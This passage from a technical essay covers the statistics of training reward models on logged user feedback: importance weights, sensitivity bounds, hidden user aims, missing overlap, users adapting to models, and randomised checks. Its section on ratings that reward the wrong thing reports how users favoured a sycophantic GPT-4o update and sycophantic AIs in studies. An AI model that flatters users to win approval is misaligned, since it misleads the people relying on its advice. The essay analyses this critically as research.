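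The limit should apply within each kind of prompt, as it does here. Sahoo and colleagues give an example with two groups, one with outcomes of +4 or −4 and the other with +10 or −10. In both groups, two-thirds of the sampled outcomes are positive, so ordinary training predicts 1.33 for the first and 3.33 for the second. At $\Gamma=1.5$, a limit within each group shrinks both predictions to zero. A single limit on the whole sample leaves the first prediction at 1.33 and cuts the second to 1.0, which reverses their order even though the groups differ only in scale.

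A $\Gamma$ large enough to be safe can be too cautious for training. At $\Gamma=2.5$, the ranges for easy and hard prompts both include 50%, so a flexible robust reward model would predict 50% for both and learn nothing from the ratings. This is partly because the worst case allows the effect of users' opinions on whether they respond to differ for every answer. If the effect were the same for all answers to a prompt, their ranking would not change.

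To compare answers, a developer could directly bound how much the ratio $q_1/q_0$ differs between two answers to the same prompt. If it differs by a factor of at most $\kappa$, the reward gap learned from the ratings is wrong by at most $\log\kappa$. With $\kappa=2$, any learned gap above 0.69 has the right sign. In the example of the correction and the agreeable answer, the ratios are 0.25 and 1, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4 to cover the error. Product staff may find it easier to judge whether a fourfold difference is plausible than to estimate every user's probability of responding.

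Sahoo and colleagues' limits can't be used with copies alone, because they reweight recorded opinions and a log of copies contains no dislikes. The developer has to assume limits on the share of liked answers that people copy instead. If people copy between 50% and 75% of the answers they like, a copy rate of 0.3 implies an approval rate between 0.4 and 0.6. If two answers to the same prompt have copy rates of 0.3 and 0.2, more people like the first unless those who like the second are less than two-thirds as likely to copy it as those who like the first. Asking a random sample of users for their opinion, whether or not they copied the answer, would let the developer estimate how often people copy answers they like instead of guessing.

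## Hidden user aims, missing overlap and users changed by the earlier model

Even if every user gave feedback, a log could mislead a developer in three ways that better propensity estimates would not fix. The people who write a particular prompt may want something from the answer that other people would not. The log may contain no answers like those the new model writes. And using the old model may have changed what people ask for and approve of.

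### Users who judge their own prompts

In many products, the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, so an aim that the log doesn't record can affect both the prompt and the judgment. For example, someone testing whether a model will say dangerous things writes risky prompts and prefers refusals, while someone who wants help mostly writes ordinary prompts and prefers full answers. Saving the old model's response probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because the aim has already influenced the prompt before the model responds.

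Users' hidden aims do little harm as long as the same kinds of people keep writing the same kinds of prompts, because the log then shows what the people who write each prompt prefer. They become a problem when different people send those prompts to the new model, or when the reward model generalizes from one kind of prompt to another.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people judged responses for helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The two parts also contain different types of prompt. An earlier research team had added synthetic labels for what someone with the other aim would have preferred, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control the *alignment* $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the user's aim. At $\rho = 0.5$, prompt type and aim are unrelated. At $\rho = 1.0$, as in the original data,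 people with each aim write only the matching type of prompt.

They trained three kinds of reward model, each on 30,000 comparisons:

- The basic model takes the user's aim as an extra input.
- The two-headed model learns one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate output network for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the user's aim from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make the guess fail, so that it drops information about the type of prompt.

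The table gives accuracy on new comparisons. In mismatched cases, the prompt is of the type that people with the other aim usually write.

| Alignment | Basic, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

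At complete alignment (1.0), all three models fell below 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing gives 50%. The helpfulness network's training data then contained no risky prompts, so it had no examples of what people who want help prefer on them. The adversarial model had the best mismatched accuracy at every lower alignment and the worst at 1.0. Mismatched accuracy was lower than matched accuracy even at 0.5, perhaps because the mismatched labels were synthetic. The drop in each model's mismatched accuracy as alignment rises is therefore better evidence of confounding than the gap between the last two columns.

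None of these models used weights. At an alignment of 0.9, a developer who knew each user's aim and each prompt's type could restore the balance by giving each of the 3,000 mismatched comparisons nine times the weight of a matched one. The effective sample size would be 10,800. At an alignment of 1.0, there would be no mismatched comparisons to weight.

The experiment also gave the models every user's aim, which a real log rarely contains. Guessing the aim from the prompt can't replace this data, because the guess adds no information to the prompt, which the reward model already sees. Two people who send the same prompt with different aims would get the same guess.

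The rest of the conversation may help reveal a user's aim, but probably not much. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with AI models and privately note why they sent messages and what they thought of the replies. When three leading models inferred these notes from the conversations, their similarity to the real notes averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a scale from 1 to 5. The notes also revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the users' messages. A developer may need only a broad category of aim, which should be easier to infer than the content of a note.

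### How far worst-case bounds help with hidden aims

A developer who doesn't know users' aims can still assume a limit on how strongly those aims affect who writes which prompt, and calculate the worst case. A small example shows how much this helps.

Suppose half of all users want help, half are testing safety, and a risky prompt has two candidate responses, a full answer and a refusal. If 80% of users who want help and 30% of testers prefer the full answer, then 55% of all users prefer it. At an alignment of 0.9, testers write 90% of the risky prompts, so the full answer's preference rate in the log is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3=0.35$. A reward model trained on the log would score the refusal higher.

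Half of all prompts are risky, so the nominal odds of writing one are 1. The odds are 9 for a tester and 1/9 for someone who wants help. A sensitivity parameter of $\Gamma=9$ is therefore large enough to account for the hidden aim, and in general $\Gamma=\rho/(1-\rho)$. The earlier formula for unseen approval rates then gives a range for the preference of all users.

| Alignment | $\Gamma$ | Rate in the log | Range for all users |
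|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| 1.0 | No limit | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.65 |

Every range contains the true rate of 0.55, so the bounds prevent a false conclusion. But when the alignment is 0.6 or higher, the range also includes 0.5, so a flexible robust reward model avoids the wrong preference only by learning nothing from this pair.

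Bounds are more informative when people largely agree. If 90% of the people who wrote a prompt prefer one response, the share of all users who prefer it is between 0.75 and 0.94 at $\Gamma=4$, so the ranking is the same anywhere in that range.

The main weakness is that calculating $\rho$ requires knowing the users' aims, which the log doesn't record. A developer who guessed $\Gamma=2$ when the alignment was 0.9 would get a range of 0.26 to 0.51, which excludes the true value. At complete alignment no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough, and the developer can narrow the range only by collecting other data.

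### Matching features instead of texts

Language models overlap in theory, but almost every response in a log of free text appears only once, and the log may contain nothing like the new model's answers.

Lin and colleagues consider the overlap condition unlikely to matter in practice, because texts share a lot of structure and developers often fine-tune a model on the same kind of text first. But when readers are shown texts from a fixed corpus, as in their own example, every other text has zero probability of being shown. Taken literally, the condition fails as soon as the new model writes a text outside that corpus. Their argument works only if new texts resemble the old ones in every way that matters to readers.

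Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's weaker condition, which requires overlap only between features, makes that assumption explicit. If $\phi(x,a)$ stands for all the features of a prompt and response that affect the reward, then

$$P(a_1\succ a_0\mid x)=P\big(a_1\succ a_0\mid \phi(x,a_1),\,\phi(x,a_0)\big),$$

and a developer can predict the choice between two new responses from logged pairs with the same features.

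Weights can use the same features. Averaging the importance weights of all responses with features $\phi$, in the proportions in which the old model writes them, gives

$$E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\Big|\,x,\phi\right]=\frac{P_\pi(\phi\mid x)}{P_{\pi_0}(\phi\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the old model chooses evenly among 1,000 wordings of the same answer, and the new model chooses evenly among ten of them. Weights based on the exact text are 100 for those ten wordings and 0 for the other 990, so the effective sample size is 1% of the number of logged records. If readers don't care about the wording, the weights can be based on the features they do care about. Those weights are all 1, so every record counts in full.

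For this to work, the list of features must be complete, and the log must contain every combination of features, including those of the prompt, that will occur with the new model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal length of a summary differs from that of a story, so a log of short summaries and long stories does not show what people think of short stories.

The developer also has to find the features, usually without labels for them. When two features almost always occur together in the log, it is hard to train a reward model that reflects which one people care about. Using features also still requires consistency and the absence of hidden confounding.

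Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlated features on UltraFeedback, which has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to decide which response won each comparison. They then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly a response's advantage on one score correlated with its advantage on the other. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners, without the scores.

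Each model was tested on two test sets. One had the same correlation as the model's training data. The other was out of distribution and contained only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The last column gives the share of conflicting pairs that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formula implies for normally distributed scores.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, out of distribution | Conflicting pairs in training |
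|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, while accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than two points. A developer who checked the reward model only on held-out records from the same log would have missed most of the loss of accuracy. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so ordinary training data can have this problem.

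Overlap was thin in this experiment but never absent, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect that enough data would solve the problem. A developer who had the feature scores could also give conflicting pairs more weight. At a correlation of 0.9, giving them half of the total weight would leave an effective sample size of about 49% of the log, which is a modest loss. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the two scores fully determined the winner except in ties. With real judgements, a developer never knows whether the list of features is complete.

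When a combination of features never appears in the log, worst-case bounds allow any approval rate from 0 to 1 for responses with that combination, whatever the value of $\Gamma$.

### Users who have adapted to the old model

So far, each person has had a fixed opinion of each response, whether or not the log contains it. But people learn from the models they use. Let $m(x,a,h)$ be the approval rate for answer $a$ to prompt $x$ among users with history $h$. The log contains opinions from users with a history of the old model, $h_{\text{old}}$, but people who use the new model will develop a different history, $h_{\text{new}}$. With perfect weights and unlimited data, the reweighted estimate still differs from the new model's true approval rate by

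$$E_\pi\big[m(x,a,h_{\text{new}})-m(x,a,h_{\text{old}})\big].$$

This breaks the consistency assumption, because the recorded verdict differs from the one the same person would give the same text after using another model. The weights don't appear in the expression, so changing them can't remove the error.

In the example with two answer styles, reweighting the log gave a predicted approval rate of 0.70 for answering easy prompts briefly and hard ones in detail. If people come to value detail and their approval of detailed answers to hard prompts rises from 50% to 60%, the true rate will be 0.75. If they tire of detail and that approval falls to 40%, the true rate will be 0.65, which is below the old model's 0.675.

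Randomised experiments show that using an AI model can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, the share of people willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. These are stated choices of whom to talk to, so they don't show how much ratings of individual responses would change.

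Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to that question. In one of their studies of 1,364 people, some had no AI and the rest discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic and neutral versions felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it was not getting to know them, and the change was probably in the users.

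Some of the change in users may be harmless, because a shift that affects every answer's score equally doesn't change the ranking. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the feeling of being understood rose faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, and such a difference can change a ranking.

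There is also evidence that people change how they write prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that left the requested action implicit was 14.9 percentage points higher in 2025. Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much the system can infer.

New users could produce the same trend even if no one learned anything. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024 and found that individuals changed little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, while changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. A change in who uses the product is a covariate shift, which weights can correct if the log records enough about users and already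 includes some who resemble the newer ones.

Habits that are stable under one model may not stay stable under the next. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that people settled into their own way of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. But when 246 of these users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again. They chose to switch, so the new model may not have caused the change, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that the dataset overrepresents heavy users. Still, a developer replacing a model should expect habits to be least stable just after the switch.

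Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change over months as their lives change, which undermines training methods that assume fixed preferences. None of these studies asked people with different histories to rate the same response, so the size of the error in a typical feedback log is unknown.

Worst-case reweighting offers little protection against changes in users' tastes. $\Gamma$ limits how wrong the selection probabilities can be, but tastes could change a great deal even if those probabilities were exactly right. A developer would have to allow for such changes separately. For example, if approval of any kind of answer might rise or fall by up to 0.05, the developer has to widen the range for a policy's approval rate by 0.05 in each direction.

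### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a log even when nobody's preferences have changed. If people reliably press thumbs-up for flattery, correct weights will give an accurate estimate of how many thumbs-up a flattering model would earn, but the developer would be wrong to treat that estimate as a measure of good advice.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates this. Before releasing it, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Judging by their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product, these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

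These users were reacting to the new model's own responses, so there was no missing overlap and no need for importance weights. At best, reweighting older ratings would have predicted the result of this test, which favoured the release. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the new signal from user ratings, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Choosing how much weight to give user ratings relative to other signals is a separate problem from reweighting individual ratings.

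In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This leaves open whether users would have tired of the flattery. If so, early ratings predicted later ones poorly, and the consistency assumption had failed. Otherwise, the ratings were stable but measured the wrong thing.

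Ibrahim and colleagues' work suggests that a liking for sycophancy doesn't depend on long exposure to it. They had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study, people rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for practical information.

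Asking users about trust instead of enjoyment might not help. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model. A developer who wants to reward good advice therefore needs some measure of its quality besides users' immediate reactions, such as expert judgement or outcomes for the people who followed it.

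## Checking a reweighted reward model and collecting data that settles the doubt

Some of these errors leave traces in the log, so a developer can look for them before paying for new judgements. Others appear only when people judge the new model's own responses. A reviewer can run five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Add up the weights and calculate the effective sample size. In the two-style example, each style's inverse propensity weights should total about 1,000, the number of prompts. The check fails if the total is far off, or if the standard error is about as large as the difference that matters. If the developer uses a propensity of 0.05 instead of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the total for detailed answers is 1,500.
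2. Compare the weighted records with the target on every recorded feature. Half of the target prompts are easy, so easy prompts should carry about half of each style's weight. For detailed answers, they carry 67% after the 0.05 error and 34% if the developer forgets the filter described earlier. Chance typically moves this share by only about 3 points.
3. Repeat the analysis with several caps and several values of $\Gamma$. The check fails if the ranking changes within the range the developer considers reasonable, as it does here with a cap of 5.
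4. Find the $\Gamma$ at which the decision is no longer safe. The check fails if a plausible hidden cause could be that strong. The ranking of the two styles is in doubt from about 1.2, and the forgotten filter alone changed the odds by a factor of 2.
5. Ask people to judge the new model's responses. The check fails if the reward model predicts these judgements much less well than it predicts held-out records from the log, or if the approval rate falls outside the worst-case range.

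A log without the difficulty column passes the first three checks. Its weights sum correctly, its recorded features balance, and capping the weights changes nothing because all answers of the same style have the same weight. Brief answers wrongly rank higher with this log, and in the fourth check that ranking holds until $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.2, so the wrong conclusion looks more robust than the right one did with the full log.

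### Why the old log can approve a wrong model

Developers often validate a reward model on records held out from the same log. If they weight those records with the same uncertain selection probabilities they used in training, the test contains the same error as the model.

Without the difficulty column, the reward model learns approval rates of 0.533 for detailed answers and 0.791 for brief ones, while the true rates are 0.65 and 0.60. The table gives the average loss of this model and of one that predicts the true rates, with equal total weight on each style.

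| Reward model | Loss on the weighted log | Loss on randomised judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the log | 0.602 | 0.721 |
| Predicts the true rates | 0.658 | 0.660 |

On the weighted log, the wrong model has the lower loss, so a larger validation set would only make the developer more confident in it. Using the held-out loss to choose a cap or a stopping point has the same problem, because that loss is lowest for the settings that best reproduce the log. Kallus and Zhou point out that capped weights can also lead to harmful policies when there is hidden confounding.

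### Judgements of the new model's responses

Nie and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Meta collected preference data in batches and retrained its reward model after each batch. The table shows how often each version agreed with annotators. Annotators talked to the model themselves in the live chats and judged responses in existing conversations for the other columns.

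| Latest training data | September 2024 pairs | December 2024 pairs | December 2024, live chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.619 | 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.669 |

A developer who tested the September version only on September pairs would have expected 72.5% accuracy, but three months later its accuracy in live chats was close to chance. The amount of data explains little of the improvement in the last row, because adding three batches raised accuracy on September pairs by less than two points. The batches may have differed in their prompts as well as their responses, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline came from changes in the chat model.

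If the accuracy on the old log is 0.725 and the true accuracy on new responses is 0.575, only about 75 new pairs are needed to detect the drop 80% of the time.

Detecting smaller changes requires more careful labels. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Measured against a single randomly chosen annotator, accuracy barely changed with training, from 59.0% to 58.9–60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Collecting several judgements per pair therefore makes progress easier to see. But a developer should also report results for the disputed pairs, because dropping them could hide differences between groups of users.

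Many experiments use a larger reward model in place of people. Researchers can then score thousands of new responses by a standard they know exactly, and see whether a smaller reward model's scores keep rising after the larger model's scores have stopped. Disagreement between the two models is a useful warning for the developer.

Agreement with a stand-in judge is weaker evidence, because the judge often satisfies assumptions that people may not. In their main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher score as the winner, so the labels contained no random error. Such a judge also labels every comparison it is given, using the same standard whoever wrote the prompt and however long they have used the product. Testing against it therefore can't reveal errors caused by users' hidden aims, selective feedback or changing preferences. If the developer trained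 the judge on the same log, it may also share the log's bias. For example, two models trained without the difficulty column would both favour brief answers.

### Fresh labels against old ones

Fresh labels from the new model's responses seem to be worth much more than old ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

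- Offline training collected all comparisons on the starting model's responses.
- Periodic training switched to the latest model's responses after every 25,600 comparisons.
- Online training updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.
- Guided online training also sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and requested a judgement on the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, according to 100 small reward networks.

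With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the guided method matched offline training with 200,000. Part of this gain came from choosing informative pairs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro generated all the preference labels and also scored the results. It sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the assumption that preferences follow that model held exactly.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, supports the same conclusion. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on preference pairs written by another model, aya-3B, it improved by at most 1.7 points over its baseline and often didn't improve at all. Training it on its own responses worked much better.

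Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier models' conversations. In a randomised test with real users, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The test changed the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not the preference labels, and it measured engagement, which is not the same as quality.

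None of these studies reweighted the old data. Ackermann and colleagues did, but they had no comparison group with fresh labels, which they considered too slow and expensive to collect. A direct comparison would need three reward models, one trained on old labels, one on the same labels with weights, and one on an equal number of fresh labels, all tested on new human judgements. Until someone runs this comparison, we won't know how much of the benefit of fresh labels can be recovered by reweighting.

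### What to record next time

Besides each response's sampling probability, the developer should record:

- the model version, sampling settings and filters, including any drafts the filters rejected;
- the probability with which the system routed the prompt to that model;
- everything the model saw, including earlier conversations, memory and custom instructions;
- which answers people saw but did not rate, and whether the product asked for feedback;
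- who judged each response and how the system chose that person.

Users' aims are harder to record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographics and past interactions. They also recommend deliberately varying features of the responses instead of collecting whatever the model writes. For the two styles, that would mean producing a detailed and a brief answer to the same prompt, both containing the same facts.

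### What to randomise

Even a small randomised share can remove biases that better records can't, but each kind of randomisation addresses only part of the problem.

| What the developer randomises | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Which response a prompt gets | Hidden causes of which answers people saw | Who uses the product, what they ask and who gives feedback |
| Which prompts a person judges | The link between people's aims and the prompts they judge | An unrepresentative group of judges, who may not know what the writer wanted |
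| Which rater judges a response | Lenient or strict raters clustering on one model or topic | A pool of raters whose tastes differ from users' |
| When the product asks for feedback | Ratings clustering at certain points in a conversation | People who ignore the request |
| Which model a user has for several weeks | Differences between people who chose different models | Changes in taste that take longer, and ratings that reward the wrong thing |

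Response probabilities don't have to be equal, provided the system records them and none is zero. Suppose the old model never gave detailed answers to easy prompts. If the developer chooses the style by coin flip for 2% of prompts, easy prompts get detailed answers 1% of the time, and each of those answers gets a weight of 100. This restores overlap between the two styles, although the estimate will be noisy until the randomised share is large enough.

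The timing of feedback matters because people rate some parts of a conversation more often than others. Nie and colleagues found that users often skipped the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. Reward models trained on these ratings then scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Asking for feedback after randomly chosen turns would reduce both problems among people who respond.

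Longer conversations need another precaution, because always continuing with the preferred response gradually biases the history towards the preferred model. When Meta's annotators compared two models, the system continued the conversation with one of the two responses at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

### What it costs to rank the two styles

A developer can work out how many randomised judgements would settle the ranking. To detect the difference between approval rates of 0.65 and 0.60 with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each style needs

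$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.65\times0.35+0.60\times0.40)}{(0.65-0.60)^2}\approx 1{,}470$$

judgements, or about 2,940 in total. More data from the old log can't replace them if a $\Gamma$ of 1.2 or more is plausible, because the range from hidden confounding doesn't shrink as the log grows.

Good records reduce the work of collecting data. If the developer records difficulty and compares the styles separately on easy and hard prompts, about 1,115 judgements per style are enough. If the old model chose styles at random with probabilities that the system saved, the developer may not need an experiment. About 4,800 judged answers from ordinary use would give the same power if everyone who sees an answer judges it. That is more than twice the 2,230 needed with equal probabilities, because the old model rarely gave some kinds of answers.

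The experiment also gives users answers they like less on average. Choosing a style by coin flip gets an average approval rate of 0.625, compared with 0.675 for the old model, so 2,940 judged answers would produce about 147 fewer approvals. If only 5% of users respond to a request for feedback, the developer has to show 58,800 answers to get 2,940 ratings. Paid raters judge everything they receive, but they aren't the people who asked the questions.

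### Combining a randomised sample with the log

Simply pooling the randomised and logged judgements wastes the experiment. If a developer adds 1,470 randomised judgements per style to 100,000 logged ones without the difficulty column, the pooled approval rates are 0.537 for detailed answers and 0.786 for brief ones, almost the same as the rates from the log alone.

It is better to use the log to predict approval and the randomised sample to correct the predictions. Let $\hat g(x,s)$ be the predicted approval rate for style $s$ on prompt $x$, and let $R_s$ be the set of $n_s$ randomised judgements of that style. The combined estimate over $N$ target prompts is

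$$\hat V(s)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(x_j,s)+\frac1{n_s}\sum_{i\in R_s}\big[y_i-\hat g(x_i,s)\big].$$

This is a doubly robust estimator with known probabilities. Without the difficulty column, $\hat g$ predicts 0.533 for every detailed answer. The randomised judgements exceed this by 0.117 on average, which brings the estimate to 0.65. A confounded log therefore does not bias the estimate, but it reduces the number of judgements needed only if its predictions explain some of the variation between prompts. If $\hat g$ gives the correct rates for easy and hard prompts, the number needed per style falls to the 1,115 calculated earlier.

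A randomised sample can also be used to find a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding in the log. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) estimate a treatment's effect in a trial, then calculate the range of effects that the observational data allow at each $\Gamma$. The lower bound is the smallest $\Gamma$ whose range is statistically compatible with the trial. They compare it with the critical value, the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the observational data are consistent with no effect. If the lower bound is higher, hidden confounding is strong enough to overturn the study's conclusion.

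They tested this on the hormone replacement data, where the time since a woman began treatment was an important hidden cause. Restricting the study to women who had not used the treatment before removed much of the confounding.

| Outcome and women included | Critical value | Lower bound on $\Gamma$ | Bound exceeds critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
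| Heart disease, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke, no earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

The method correctly stopped flagging heart disease once the main hidden cause was gone. It still flagged stroke, which fits experts' view that other hidden causes remain.

For the two styles without the difficulty column, the critical value is about 2.2. With unlimited data from both sources, the lower bound would be about 2.6, so the method would flag the log. With 1,470 randomised judgements per style and a very large log, the lower bound would typically be about 2.3. A developer using the same log for other decisions would then know that a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 is too small for the log as a whole.

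Showing that a log is badly confounded can take far fewer judgements than ranking the styles. In the log, detailed answers are 0.26 behind, but they are really 0.05 ahead. If the log is large, about 40 randomised judgements per style would be enough to detect this discrepancy of 0.31 80% of the time.

But the bound can be much lower than the true value. Here the true value is 7.4, but the bound can't rise above 2.6 because difficulty only loosely predicts approval. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also warn that the method misses biases that cancel out on average, and that confounding could be stronger among people the trial didn't cover. They assume the treatment has the same effect in both datasets for people with the same recorded features. If users' tastes change between the log and the experiment, this will look like hidden confounding, so a developer should collect the randomised sample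 while the log is still accumulating.
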